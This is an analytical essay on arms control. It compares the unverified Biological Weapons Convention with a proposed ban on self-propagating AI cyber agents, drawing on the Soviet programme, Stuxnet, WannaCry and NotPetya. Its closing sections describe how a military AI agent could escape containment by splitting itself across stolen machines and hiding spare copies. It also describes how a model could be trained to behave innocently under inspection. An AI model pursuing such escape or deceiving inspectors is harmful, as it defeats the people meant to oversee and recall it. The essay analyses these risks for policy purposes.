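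*Russia Commits to End Biological Weapons Program* (Dybvik, 1992) quotes an American official who promised that the agreement would give "unprecedented access", including samples, recordings and interviews with workers. According to Hansard (1994), the record of the British Parliament, British and American experts had visited five non-military sites by April 1994. They saw large production lines in hardened buildings, chambers for testing sprays of germs, and space for filling weapons.

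The rules made it hard to learn more. Some plants shared their grounds with other suspicious organisations, and Russia insisted that each organisation was a separate site, so the visitors could see the neighbouring buildings only by giving up visits elsewhere. Rules drawn up in 1994 limited each visit to two days.

Russia demanded visits in return. Its experts went to two sites owned by the American drug company Pfizer, a government animal disease laboratory and a British vaccine firm. Pfizer was worried about its commercial secrets and admitted them only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. At one Pfizer site the visitors found equipment from a plant built in the 1940s to make anthrax and fill weapons with it. The visits allowed Russia to present the suspicion as mutual, although only Russia had recently admitted to an illegal programme.

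At the last technical meeting, in October 1994, Russia gave an account of its past programme that fell far short of what the other two governments had expected. Leitenberg blames the Russian negotiators for running the talks "into the ground" by 1996, and Yeltsin for losing interest. The US government had also lost interest. In April 1996 the Russian foreign minister wrote to his American counterpart about the talks and received no answer.

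British and American inspectors never got into the main military laboratories. In December 1998 Russian and American officers agreed in principle to visit each other's biological defence sites, but in 2014 Leitenberg reported that the Russian Defence Ministry's three major institutes were still closed to outsiders. Zilinskas found the same secrecy in 2016 and thought Russia might build a new programme.

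Western funding gained more access to Russian sites than the talks did. Many former weapons scientists had lost their wages, and Western governments paid them to do peaceful research. By 1998 one international centre in Moscow was supporting 1,055 biologists. The joint projects gave American scientists access to laboratories that had once been top secret, and Leitenberg believes the projects provided good assurance that the Biopreparat and agricultural sites had turned to legitimate work. But these programmes did not extend to the three military institutes, and they depended on an economic collapse, which treaty negotiators cannot count on.

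### The treaty's own remedies

Under the Convention, a party that suspects a violation can consult the other parties under Article V or complain to the Security Council under Article VI. In 1986 the parties agreed on procedures for a formal meeting where all of them can discuss an allegation. A complaint must include evidence. If the Council opens an investigation, every party must cooperate, but the treaty does not specify how the Council should conduct one.

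No state filed an Article VI complaint over the Soviet programme, although the United States reported it to Congress every year from 1984. A Security Council inquiry needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto, according to Security Council Report's *Ukraine* (2022), so the Soviet Union, like any permanent member, could have blocked an inquiry into itself or an ally.

The first formal meeting under Article V took place in 1997, after Cuba accused the United States of spreading insects to damage its crops. The meeting reached no conclusion. Russia called the second in 2022, a few months after invading Ukraine, and accused Ukraine and the United States of running military biological programmes in Ukrainian laboratories.

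According to Lentzos's *Biological weapon allegations*, Russia's case against the United States and Ukraine rested on an American patent, germs kept in Ukrainian laboratories, a Turkish drone that could spray more than 20 litres of aerosol, and American funding for the laboratories. All four can have peaceful explanations, and the funding came from a programme meant to reduce biological threats. Of the 90 states that attended the meeting, 42 rejected the allegations. Eight said Russia had raised questions the two countries should answer, but none of the eight directly accused them of a violation. The meeting was inconclusive again because the parties decide by consensus, as Arms Control Law's *Russia's apoplexy over biological research* (2022) explains.

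In October Russia filed the first complaint ever made under Article VI. It submitted a 310-page dossier of the same evidence and proposed that the Council's fifteen members form a commission and report by the end of November. A United Nations disarmament official told the Council that the UN knew of no such weapons programme in Ukraine and had neither the mandate nor the technical capacity to investigate.

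The Council voted on 2 November. The United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint* (2022) gives the result as two votes in favour (Russia and China), three against (the United States, Britain and France) and ten abstentions. The proposal failed because it needed nine votes in favour. Even if it had received them, any of the three opponents could have vetoed it, including the United States, which was one of the accused.

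The Council probably reached the right result, given how weak the evidence was, but it judged the accuser's dossier without conducting its own inquiry. A well-founded complaint against a permanent member would have faced the same veto. Several states, including Brazil and India, argued that the case showed that a proper verification system was needed.

### Why other states did not rearm

Britain and the United States did not restart their own weapons programmes when they learned the truth about the Soviet one. In the Trilateral Statement, all three governments agreed that biological weapons "have no place in their Armed Forces". The declaration is weak evidence, since Moscow had broken a similar promise for years, but Cross and Carus also count no new British or American programme. In 2001, journalists revealed the closest thing to an exception, secret American biodefence research that came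 close to the treaty's limits.

The 1980s were a harder test of the ban than the early 1990s. American intelligence believed in the 1980s that the Soviet Union was probably making germ weapons, and the United States still did not restart its own program. By the time Alibek arrived in the West, the Soviet Union had dissolved and Yeltsin had promised to stop the work, so other states had little reason to match the Soviet program.

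This restraint fits Kissinger's view that the weapons were of little use for retaliation or deterrence. In September 1992 a senior State Department official called them "enormously ineffective" but also "weapons of terror" that could cause enormous losses. Another official explained that soldiers, unlike civilians, can protect themselves.

The norm is easier to see in how governments behaved once accused. Yazov wanted to keep lying because the truth would discredit years of Soviet statements. The State Department official saw Yeltsin's promises as part of Russia's effort to become "a member in good standing of the community of nations". Neither example shows that the norm kept Washington or London from rearming.

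Such restraint is not automatic. Soviet officials had accepted the same treaty, but apparently responded to the supposed American cheating by making more anthrax.

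## Why the Convention has no inspections and whether they would have helped

The first draft of the Convention, which Britain presented in July 1969, did not provide for regular visits to laboratories. British officials doubted that inspectors could police a science in which the same work serves both medicine and war. Lewis (2026) writes in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* that restrictions on breweries were even considered in early efforts to control biological weapons, because brewing equipment can also produce germs for weapons.

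Britain proposed investigations after the event instead. Under its draft, a state that believed it had suffered a germ attack could ask the United Nations Secretary-General to investigate, and a state that suspected another of making or keeping the weapons could complain to the Security Council. The draft also banned research aimed at producing weapons.

In March 1971 the Soviet Union dropped its demand for a single treaty on chemical and biological weapons. That August the American and Soviet delegations submitted identical drafts, which left out the research ban and the Secretary-General's investigations and kept only the complaint to the Security Council.

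Neither superpower had much reason to want inspections. Moscow generally refused to admit foreign inspectors. In the 1960s it had rejected an American plan to freeze missile numbers that required visits to missile and space-launch sites, as Vaynman and Volpe recount in *Dual Use Deception* (2023). The United States had already decided to give up its biological weapons whatever the Soviet Union did, so it probably saw little to lose in a treaty without inspections.

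The British provisions would not have helped much against the Soviet programme. Under them, the Secretary-General could have investigated an attack on another country, but the anthrax at Sverdlovsk leaked from a Soviet base and killed Soviet citizens. Other governments would still have had to go to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

### Declarations and the rejected protocol

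The yearly declarations that the parties introduced in 1986 were a modest substitute for inspections. In 1991 the parties expanded them to cover defensive research programmes, vaccine factories and any weapons work since 1946. In the record year, 113 parties submitted declarations, about 60 percent of the total. Nobody checks the declarations, so a government with a secret programme can leave it out. A false declaration can still help other governments by giving them a specific statement to challenge. The United States, for example, has challenged Russia's declarations for leaving out military sites.

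Also in 1991, the parties asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to study whether verification was technically possible. The group examined 21 methods in 1992 and 1993, including satellite images, audits, interviews, sampling and permanent monitoring. It found that no single method would be enough, but that combinations could increase confidence that states were complying. Encouraged by this finding, the parties began negotiating a legally binding protocol in 1995.

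By 2001 negotiators had a draft protocol of about 200 pages. It would have required states to declare their most relevant facilities, such as high-security laboratories and those used in defensive programmes. A new international organisation would have visited some of these at random, and could have investigated a suspicious site or outbreak at a party's request.

The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. Its negotiator argued that the protocol would not catch or deter cheats, that visits would endanger American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets, and that the text could weaken export controls on sensitive equipment. The first two objections are compatible, because visitors could learn an honest drug company's secrets yet find nothing at a weapons laboratory that had cleaned up in advance. The government also had secret biodefence research to protect, which journalists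 revealed a few weeks after the rejection.

*For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) reports that the talks collapsed and little has happened since. Fluegel adds that some specialists increasingly believe true verification may be impossible because biotechnology is dual-use.

### The working group in 2026

The 2022 review conference put verification back on the agenda when it created the current working group. The group had 60 days of meetings over four years to cover seven subjects, one of which is compliance and verification. It failed to finish its report in December 2025. Russia then blocked the agenda of the parties' annual meeting, which ended after a day, according to *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), an article on the disarmament blog The Trench.

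In February 2026 the delegations agreed that the 2027 review conference should set up another group, open to all parties, to work on compliance and verification. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes the delegations' disagreements over what the group should do. Some insisted that verification had to be legally binding to be effective, while others also wanted to consider voluntary measures. The United States proposed that verification should cover only Articles I and II, which contain the ban and the duty to destroy existing weapons. Many others wanted it to cover more of the treaty, and some wanted to include Article X, which promises peaceful scientific cooperation.

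At the August session, delegations settled most of the text on what the new group could discuss, although the United States again raised questions about the words "legally-binding". By the end, they had agreed at least informally on 93.5 percent of the draft report. That figure overstates how close the group was to success, because any delegation can block the whole report and states may abandon what they have accepted if the rest fails. CBW Events notes that Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, and that one of the hardest remaining disputes, over restrictions on trade in biological materials and equipment, is decades old. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement the process "risks imploding".

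The tenth and last session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026. Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Chief Warns AI Boosting Biological Weapons Threat* (2026) reports that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told the session that biological weapons could cause a catastrophe from which the world would never recover, and that AI could greatly increase the threat. The delegations have until 11 December to reach an agreement, which would only set up another group to discuss verification, more than half a century after the treaty took effect.

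### The American AI proposal

The United States had seemed to change its position in September 2025, when President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Convention "by pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Russia called the idea "brilliant", according to Fluegel.

The White House published no plan. On 15 December 2025 American officials held a lunchtime event in Geneva, where Thomas DiNanno, an under secretary of state, listed possible uses of AI, such as helping governments fill in their declarations or flagging worrying research. The Trench reports that DiNanno turned to verification only in the last paragraph of his speech and did not connect it with AI. The proposal then seems to have disappeared from the negotiations. CBW Events, which covered the February and August sessions day by day, records no American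 text on it.

AI could still help without anyone entering a laboratory. Georgetown Security Studies Review suggests using it to compare states' declarations with public and commercial data in many languages and look for omissions. This might produce leads, such as a large purchase of fermenters by an institute that has declared nothing, but someone would still have to find out what the fermenters contained. Software can also analyse only the information it has, and Soviet officials kept most of the important information out of public view. Fluegel writes that experts disagree about how useful AI would be, but that none expects it to solve the problem alone.

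### Detection and disclosure

The political scientists Vaynman and Volpe have a theory of why states accept inspectors for some weapons and not others. An arms control agreement has to reveal enough to expose cheating, but not so much that it endangers the states that comply. Whether an agreement can do both depends partly on the technology.

Whether a ban needs inspections depends partly on how easily an outsider can tell military work from civilian work. The technology's size and appearance affect this, as do the way people develop and deploy it and the time it takes to convert it from one use to the other. A battleship has heavy guns and armour that a cargo ship lacks, so the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 did not need inspectors. But a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so someone has to go inside and check.

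The other consideration is how widely armed forces and industry use the technology, which Vaynman and Volpe call integration. Nuclear plants are expensive and mostly separate from everything else, so an inspector who visits one learns little about a country's tanks or its other industries. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear trade secrets, but they mentioned no risk beyond the nuclear programme. West Germany eventually accepted inspections. When a technology is widely used, an inspector checking one weapon may learn about many others.

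Verification is hardest when a technology is widely used and its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. Inspectors then need so much access that they would learn too many secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone" and illustrate it with anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a complete ban on such weapons would be impossible to verify, and that the inspections needed could expose secrets about other American space systems.

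Vaynman and Volpe rate 24 military technologies on these two scales. Four of their ratings matter most here:

| Technology | Can outsiders easily tell military from civilian work? | Military use | Civilian use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | No | Narrow | Narrow | Treaty with intrusive inspections |
| Chemical | No | Narrow | Wide | Treaty with intrusive inspections |
| Biological, since 1953 | No | Narrow | Wide | Treaty without verification |
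| Cyber | No | Wide | Wide | No treaty |

The ratings explain the contrast between nuclear and cyber weapons well, but they explain the two cases in between, chemical and biological weapons, less well. Chemical and biological technology have the same ratings, but Vaynman and Volpe put only biological technology in the dead zone. They emphasise the narrow military role of chemical weapons, although by their own account biological weapons had a narrow role too. They count the Convention as only moderate support for their theory, because states did reach an agreement.

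The theory also fits the American refusal of 2001 better than the original decision to omit inspections. The modern biotechnology industry hardly existed in 1972, so there were fewer commercial secrets to lose.

### Why chemical weapons have inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, shows that inspections are possible even though chemicals have wide civilian use. Its parties declare their weapons and relevant factories. Inspectors monitored the destruction of all declared stockpiles, which ended in 2023, and they still routinely visit chemical plants.

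A party can also demand a challenge inspection of any declared or undeclared site in another member state. The host may protect unrelated secrets but cannot refuse the visit, and only a three-quarters vote of the organisation's executive council can stop it. By the most recent count, no party had used this right. A government that demands an inspection may have to reveal how it got its information, and may face a demand to inspect its own sites in return. It also risks making a state that is violating the treaty look compliant if the inspectors find nothing.

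Chemical weapons are physically easier to check than biological ones. An army needs tons of nerve agent for a large attack, and inspectors can compare a factory's purchases of ingredients with its output. Bacteria can multiply from a small vial within days, and staff can sterilise a fermenter with steam before visitors arrive. Several states also admitted to having chemical weapons, so inspectors had stockpiles to count, whereas no state admitted to having a biological arsenal when the protocol talks began.

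Commercial interests also mattered. Vaynman and Volpe note that chemical companies pressed for limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets. Negotiators satisfied them, but drug companies were harder to persuade because a strain or a production process may be among their most valuable property. Pfizer's reluctance to admit Russian visitors in the 1990s was an early sign of this.

Chemical weapons inspections have been better at confirming the destruction of declared weapons than at finding hidden ones. Syria joined the treaty in 2013 and gave up a large declared stockpile under international supervision, but investigators later concluded that its air force had kept using chemical weapons. Inspectors confirmed in 2017 that Russia had destroyed everything it had declared. The following year, according to the British government, Russian agents used a nerve agent in an attempted murder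 in Salisbury. Similar inspections might therefore have missed a small biological programme, but the Soviet programme was large.

### What inspectors would have found at Biopreparat

The British and American visits of the early 1990s are the best guide to what inspections might have achieved. The first visits produced suspicion but no proof, even though Pasechnik had told the visitors what to look for. Routine inspectors would have lacked his information, although their hosts might have had less time to prepare.

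Inspectors at Stepnogorsk in the 1980s could have asked which civilian product needed such enormous fermenters and why the buildings were so strong. They might not have found much anthrax, though, because the plant was on standby for wartime, and empty fermenters would have been suspicious without proving a violation.

After the 1991 war, UN inspectors in Iraq had much greater powers than any treaty would have given them, and could go almost anywhere and take samples. Iraq claimed that its main biological weapons plant, Al Hakam, made animal feed. The inspectors discovered that Iraq had imported far more growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which bacteria multiply, than its hospitals could have used. In July 1995 Iraq admitted making biological agents, but it admitted putting them into weapons only after a senior official defected the next month. The inspections worked, but they took four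 years in a defeated country under sanctions.

Regular inspections would probably have limited the Soviet programme rather than prevented it. The Soviet government could have moved the work to closed military bases and denied that the bases had anything to do with biology. But inspections would have made a programme of that size much harder to hide, and the government probably expanded it partly because it was confident of keeping it secret. A smaller programme would have been less dangerous, even if nobody found it.

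A right to investigate suspicious outbreaks might have been even more useful. The source of the 1979 Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak remained in question for 13 years. Meselson's team traced it to Compound 19 without entering the compound. Investigators with access to the city in 1979 could have done the same work in weeks, before the KGB confiscated the hospital records.

In 1972 the Soviet Union would probably not have signed a treaty that gave foreigners such access. If other states had insisted on inspections, there might have been no treaty, and the Soviet programme would then have been legal. This is the main argument for accepting an unverified ban, but it holds only if such a ban does some good.

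### Inspecting code

Inspectors would have even less to look at under a cyber ban. Brown and Friedman argue that an offensive cyber centre would look like a software company or a defensive military command. All three employ programmers, run large networks and study flaws in software. A biological weapons plant at least needs fermenters, and usually a way to protect its workers from infection.

Nuclear inspectors can often rely on physical measurements. A 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned one type of Soviet missile but allowed another that looked similar. Experts developed a detector that told the two apart by the neutrons from their warheads, without opening the missiles. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI has no comparable test. Researchers are studying models' internal workings to learn what the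 models can do, but their methods do not yet give results that all experts would accept as conclusive.

An inspector could run the model and see whether it spreads through a test network. If it did, that would show it can copy itself, but many commercial models may be able to do that too. If it did not, the owner might have trained it to refuse without a secret instruction, or shown the inspector a different model. Before an inspection, the owner could also delete the program or move it to another building, which takes far less time than cleaning a fermenter.

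Inspecting code would also expose more than inspecting laboratories. Under a ban on self-propagation, a military hacking unit could lawfully keep other attack tools, and inspectors would have to examine them to make sure none could spread on its own. Many such tools depend on software flaws that the software's maker does not know about. An inspector who learned of a flaw could have it fixed, which would make the tool useless, or could pass it to a rival government. No state is likely to show foreign inspectors its collection of these flaws.

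Large AI models make this problem somewhat easier because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, in data centres that use a great deal of electricity and are hard to hide from satellites. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) compares counting these chips to tracking uranium. A state that reported its chips honestly would struggle to train a large new model in secret.

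Counting chips would not show what they were used for. The same data centre can train a model to find and repair software flaws or to exploit them. Inspectors might need some access to the code, the hardware or the model itself to tell the difference, and the same paper notes that nuclear arms control offers no precedent for such checks. Inspections on this scale may also be unaffordable.

Instead of training a large model, a state might be able to download one that a company had already released and adapt it for hacking with far less computing power. The finished files would fit on a portable drive. Inspectors keep track of uranium because every extra nuclear bomb needs more of it, but a program can be copied without using up any material.

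A government that ran thousands of agents from its own data centres would need many chips, although inspectors might mistake the activity for an ordinary commercial service. A self-propagating agent could run on its victims' computers instead, if they were powerful enough. Inspectors would then learn little about how far it could spread by counting its owner's chips, so this method would work worst against the self-propagating weapons the ban was meant to stop.

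## Whether states want self-propagating code enough to keep it

If inspectors could do little to police code, a ban on self-propagating AI agents would depend on states having little interest in such weapons. Revulsion held states back from germ weapons, as did doubts about their military value, including the fear that a disease would spread back to the country that released it. Neither has kept states from using computer worms. Since 2009 governments have apparently released at least three that spread around the world. None was part of an open war, although Russia was already backing separatists in eastern Ukraine when it used one to attack the country's computers in 2017. Historians know of no comparable use of germs since 1945.

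### Stuxnet

Stuxnet targeted the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, whose control computers were not connected to the internet. The worm therefore spread on USB sticks, and across local networks through flaws in Windows, until it reached a computer that engineers used to program the plant's controllers. It then altered the controllers so that the centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, sped up and slowed down until some broke. Meanwhile, the operators saw normal readings.

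By the end of September 2010 the American security company Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers in more than 155 countries, about 60 percent of them in Iran. Each copy of the worm recorded the computers it had passed through. Symantec used these records to trace 12,000 infections back to ten initial infections at five organisations with a presence in Iran.

The makers had put some limits on the worm. The destructive part acted only on its intended target, and a copy on a USB stick deleted itself after infecting three computers.

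An Iranian official said in November 2010 that "Westerners" had sent a virus to the country's nuclear sites. In June 2012, the New York Times attributed the virus to the United States and Israel. *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (D'Ascanio, 2015) reproduces part of that report. The Washington Post reported the same conclusion that week, according to Small Wars Journal's *Stuxnet was Work of U.S. and Israeli Experts* (2012). Both newspapers relied on unnamed officials. The United States had not admitted using cyber weapons, and neither country suffered any known penalty.

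The officials told the Times that the worm was never supposed to leave Natanz, and that a programming error let it escape on an engineer's computer. Symantec's records suggest that it spread from the five organisations through their business partners. The attackers probably planned for some spread, because a worm must infect many computers to reach an unconnected one. Symantec thought they may have accepted the "collateral damage" as necessary.

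President Obama ordered the attacks to continue after he learned of the escape. According to the Times, another version of the worm then disabled nearly 1,000 of the plant's 5,000 centrifuges. But the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, dated a loss of about that size to late 2009 or early 2010, before the escape became known. On either account, the worm did temporary damage that would otherwise have required bombs or saboteurs.

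### WannaCry and NotPetya

On 12 May 2017, WannaCry began encrypting the files on Windows computers and demanding a ransom, but paying did not unlock them. It copied itself from machine to machine through a flaw that the US National Security Agency had kept secret until a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published some of the agency's tools. MPR News' *U.S. says North Korea 'directly responsible' for 'WannaCry' ransomware attack* (2017) reports that it hit more than 300,000 computers in 150 countries. Britain's health service was among the worst affected. The worm stopped spreading after a programmer found a kill switch in its code.

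At a White House briefing on 19 December 2017, the homeland security adviser, Tom Bossert, blamed North Korea. Britain, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Japan had seen the American analysis and agreed. Bossert said the damage depended on how well each victim had defended itself rather than on the attacker's intent. The attack badly affected computers in Russia and China, two of North Korea's few partners. North Korea itself had little to fear because few people there can use the internet.

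North Korea does not seem to have gained much from WannaCry. Bossert thought that it had collected little money and that it aimed to cause havoc, though a badly made ransom scheme would have looked much the same. He also admitted that the United States had few ways left to put more pressure on the country. In September 2018 American prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok, and the Treasury imposed sanctions on him and his employer, according to the South China Morning Post's *US charges North Korean programmer Park Jin-hyok over WannaCry, Sony cyberattacks*.

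NotPetya followed on 27 June 2017. The attackers hid it in an update to accounting software that many Ukrainian companies used. Inside a company, it spread using the same leaked flaw and stolen passwords. It scrambled each computer's data, with no real way to recover it. The Maritime Executive's *Six Russian GRU Agents Indicted in Connection With NotPetya Attack* describes how it then moved from one corporate network to another and reached dozens of unrelated companies.

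NotPetya cost the Danish shipping company Maersk 300 million dollars. Even so, the security company ESET estimated that 80 percent of the damage was in Ukraine (Axios, *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation*, 2018). CyberScoop reports estimates of the worldwide cost as high as 10 billion dollars. Some of the harm came back to Russia, where the state-controlled oil company Rosneft reported an attack on its servers the same day.

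Britain blamed the Russian military for NotPetya on 15 February 2018. The White House did the same hours later, calling the attack "reckless and indiscriminate" and promising "international consequences". The next month the American government imposed sanctions on five organisations and 19 people for NotPetya and other Russian operations, including interference in the 2016 election, as the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Cyber Actors for Interference with the 2016 U.S. Elections* sets out. In October 2020 a grand jury indicted six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency.

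The European Union took three years to act. Its first sanctions for cyber attacks, imposed in July 2020, covered both WannaCry and NotPetya and consisted of travel bans and asset freezes, according to EEAS's *EU imposes the first ever sanctions against cyber-attacks*. These are mild penalties for billions of dollars of damage, and an officer who stays in Russia is unlikely ever to stand trial. But governments worked out who was responsible within about eight months in both cases, so a state that releases a conspicuous worm can't count on staying anonymous.

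### The case against the precedent

Brown and Friedman, writing before the two worms of 2017, think the biological treaty is a poor guide to cyber weapons. They accept that states will sign a ban they cannot verify, but argue that the usefulness of the weapons mattered more than verification. Some states gave up germ and chemical weapons because they saw little use in them, and others probably never sought them for the same reason. Cyber weapons, they say, already do many jobs extremely well, and programmers keep finding new uses for them.

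The low cost of cyber weapons makes the problem worse. When a weapon is expensive, only a few states have it. They can watch one another, and each has reason to fear that cheating would bring retaliation or destroy the agreement. Germ weapons are cheap by military standards, but Brown and Friedman judge that a cyber attack costs far less and requires more common skills. Many more governments and private groups could therefore break a ban.

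They also doubt that revulsion would help. States first outlawed poison and gas because both seemed to cause needless suffering. Cyber weapons are "elegant in use" and generally leave no images of the dead for television. If they are no worse than ordinary weapons, and states will keep fighting and spying, it is hard to see what moral argument would single them out.

In 2015, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) similarly argued that many countries accepted the biological weapons ban because they had concluded that the weapons did little for their security. Countries use cyber tools, it said, for police work, espionage, counter-intelligence, sabotage, deterrence and war. It added that the usual controls on access to germs, such as licensing laboratories, make little sense for a technology that people can get anywhere.

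In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Timothy Dubber and Seth Lazar argue against banning such agents. They say the weapons would be cheap, easy to deny using, and especially useful to small powers. A ban, in their view, would not restrain criminals or the most reckless governments, and it might make everyone else complacent about defence. They would rather keep the technology from spreading, develop ways to disable hostile agents, and make power and water systems able to run without computers.

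The attacks of 2017 support much of this. Dubber and Lazar note that WannaCry and NotPetya were only a few hundred kilobytes each and could not adapt to what they encountered, yet together did more than $14 billion in damage. But worms are cheap to build mainly for attackers who do not mind whom they hit, and a careful worm costs far more. Symantec estimated that Stuxnet may have taken five to ten core developers six months, plus testers and managers, and the Times reported that its makers rehearsed the attack on centrifuges that Libya had surrendered.

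The argument about images has also held up fairly well. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) reports that NotPetya cut off a Pennsylvania hospital group for about a week from the computers it used for surgery, heart patients and X-rays, and also made patients' histories and laboratory records unavailable. This was dangerous, but blank screens in a hospital horrify people less than a ward full of smallpox patients would.

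### Giving up worms and keeping the rest

Brown and Friedman, like CFR, were writing about cyber weapons in general. States can do almost everything on CFR's list without a program that copies itself, so a ban on propagation alone would leave them free to spy and to sabotage one network at a time. A spy usually wants access to a few chosen computers without being noticed, so a worm that spreads to 150 countries is poorly suited to spying.

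A state that gave up worms but kept ordinary hacking would be in a similar position to the United States in 1969, which could give up biological weapons partly because it kept nuclear weapons. The comparison works only if the weapons a state keeps can achieve what the one it gives up could. Whether ordinary hacking is better than a worm depends on what the attacker wants.

Stuxnet is the best evidence that states have a use for self-propagating code. Its makers had to get into a plant with no outside connection, and self-copying was probably the most practical way to do it without recruiting someone inside. But as the worm spread, security companies obtained copies, analyzed them and published how it worked. WannaCry earned its operators little money. NotPetya served Russia's campaign against Ukraine, where it did most of its damage, but its spread abroad brought Russia little besides sanctions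 and indictments.

On this record, self-copying has clearly been worth having only once, for a narrow purpose. AI might reduce its value further, because a government can now run many agents at once from its own servers. But AI might also make self-copying more valuable for attacks on isolated plants, where code can't receive instructions from its operator. An agent that could examine the network and choose its own route would be much more useful there than a worm with a fixed routine.

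Dubber and Lazar describe another possible use, a "cyber dead hand", an agent that would retaliate automatically if an enemy killed a country's leaders or cut the country off from the internet. They expect it to appeal most to small states that cannot afford nuclear weapons. The agent would have to copy itself to other machines, because if it existed only on its owner's servers, it would go down with them. Ordinary hacking could not replace such a weapon, so a state that wanted one would have a strong reason to stay out of a ban or cheat on it.

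A dead hand would be hard to use as a deterrent, however. To be deterred, the enemy would have to know about it, and would then search its own networks for copies. As with biological weapons, a party to a ban could not announce that it had the weapon.

### Whether worms have become rarer

No state seems to have released a worm as damaging as NotPetya since 2017. If governments have deliberately stopped using such weapons, a ban would require them to give up something they have already abandoned in practice, as the Convention did for the Western powers.

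States have not entirely stopped using self-propagating code. The GRU's malware against the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea disrupted thousands of computers and spread by itself, but only within the Games' network. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, attackers used data-wiping software there with a worm component that also spread only within local networks. Both resemble the agent confined to one network, which is the borderline case for a ban.

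The better-known recent operations using AI have been espionage. Csernatoni and Pawlak describe a Russian group whose data-stealing program queried a language model during attacks on Ukrainian targets. They also report that groups working for China, Iran and North Korea used Google's Gemini for tasks such as scouting targets and writing deceptive emails. None of these operations required software that spread by itself.

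The gap since NotPetya is weak evidence of restraint, because big worms were never common. WannaCry and NotPetya came within seven weeks of each other and relied on the same leaked flaw, so the three famous worms amount to two episodes, seven or eight years apart. If such episodes happen at random at about that rate, the chance of nine years without one is roughly 30 percent. Two episodes are also too few to estimate a rate with confidence.

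Even a real decline could have several causes. Governments may have disliked the sanctions or the harm to their own companies. They may have lacked another flaw as widespread as the one that leaked in 2017, or found that quieter methods got them what they wanted. If quieter methods were enough, a ban would be easy to sign and would change little. If governments lacked a suitable flaw, an AI system that was good at finding flaws would supply one, and the worms might return. Whatever the cause, outsiders could not tell from a decline in use what governments keep in reserve.

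The official condemnations are slightly better evidence that a norm might form. Bossert defended the American practice of keeping secret about 10 percent of the software flaws its agencies find, and contrasted it with North Korea's attack on "150 countries and hundreds of thousands of computers". The White House criticised NotPetya in similar terms. In both cases the US government objected to indiscriminate attacks rather than to self-copying as such, which it had used itself if it helped to build Stuxnet.

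### Protecting one's own side

A state can protect itself from its own worm much more easily than from its own germs. Brown and Friedman suggest that once others discover a cyber weapon, the programmers who made it can tell their own country's defenders which flaws to fix. Protecting people from a disease would take a vaccine and a campaign to administer it. A government could also fix the flaws before releasing the worm, much as the Soviet Union had vaccinated its own people against smallpox.

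WannaCry shows that patching can work. Microsoft had issued a fix two months before the attack, and Bossert credited the company with sparing many American targets. But a state that wants to patch its own systems before launching an attack has to keep the flaw secret. If it tells every bank and hospital to install a fix, foreign experts will get the fix and work out what it repairs. If it patches only its ministries and armed forces, most of its economy remains exposed.

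Patching also blocks only the routes that the defender knows about. NotPetya arrived after two months of publicity about the flaw, but it could also spread using stolen passwords. Three American victims alone lost nearly a billion dollars. A country's companies depend on foreign suppliers, ports and customers whose computers its government cannot patch. When NotPetya closed Maersk's terminals, it disrupted trade far beyond the company.

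How much a state has to fear from its own code therefore depends on how closely it is connected to its victims. Having few shared software and business links with them would protect it, as the ocean does in Zilinskas's account of Soviet planning. North Korea has something like this protection, but the United States, China and most of Europe do not. These large, connected economies have the most reason to want a ban, while North Korea, which has the worst record, has the least.

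Leaks are another form of blowback. Both worms of 2017 used a flaw that came from an American arsenal, and other governments used it against British hospitals and American companies. A worm makes such leaks more likely because it delivers a copy of itself to every victim. With an AI agent, the copy might be worth much more. Dubber and Lazar warn that someone who obtained only the model's weights, the files that contain what it has learned, might be able to rebuild the weapon.

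The risk of blowback has not yet deterred the governments that used worms. Obama decided to continue the operation after Stuxnet escaped, much as the Soviet Union kept smallpox in its arsenal after the outbreak at Aralsk. Obama's decision was easier to justify, since the escaped worm did little harm to the computers it reached. We can conclude only that governments will accept the risk from worms they believe they understand.

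### An agent its owner could not recall

Dubber and Lazar argue that a military AI agent would be much harder to contain than earlier worms. Once it had put copies of itself on networks around the world, defenders would have to find every copy. The agent might also split its model into pieces, run them on different computers, and keep spare copies of each piece. If defenders shut down some of the computers, the rest could take over and replace them.

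Dubber and Lazar argue that an agent could move a huge model without attracting attention, since thieves have taken hundreds of gigabytes from large companies before anyone noticed. The agent could also install the full model only on powerful, unmonitored machines and leave tiny programs elsewhere to call on it. They concede that a model split across machines with slow, unreliable connections would run poorly. In 2025 they thought a workable version was probably a few years away for a well-funded state.

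AI systems have since become better at breaking into networks without help. Csernatoni and Pawlak report that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step intrusion in tests by Britain's AI Security Institute. It struggled against a network with strong, active defences. The test did not measure whether a model could survive for months on stolen computers, the ability that matters most for Dubber and Lazar's argument.

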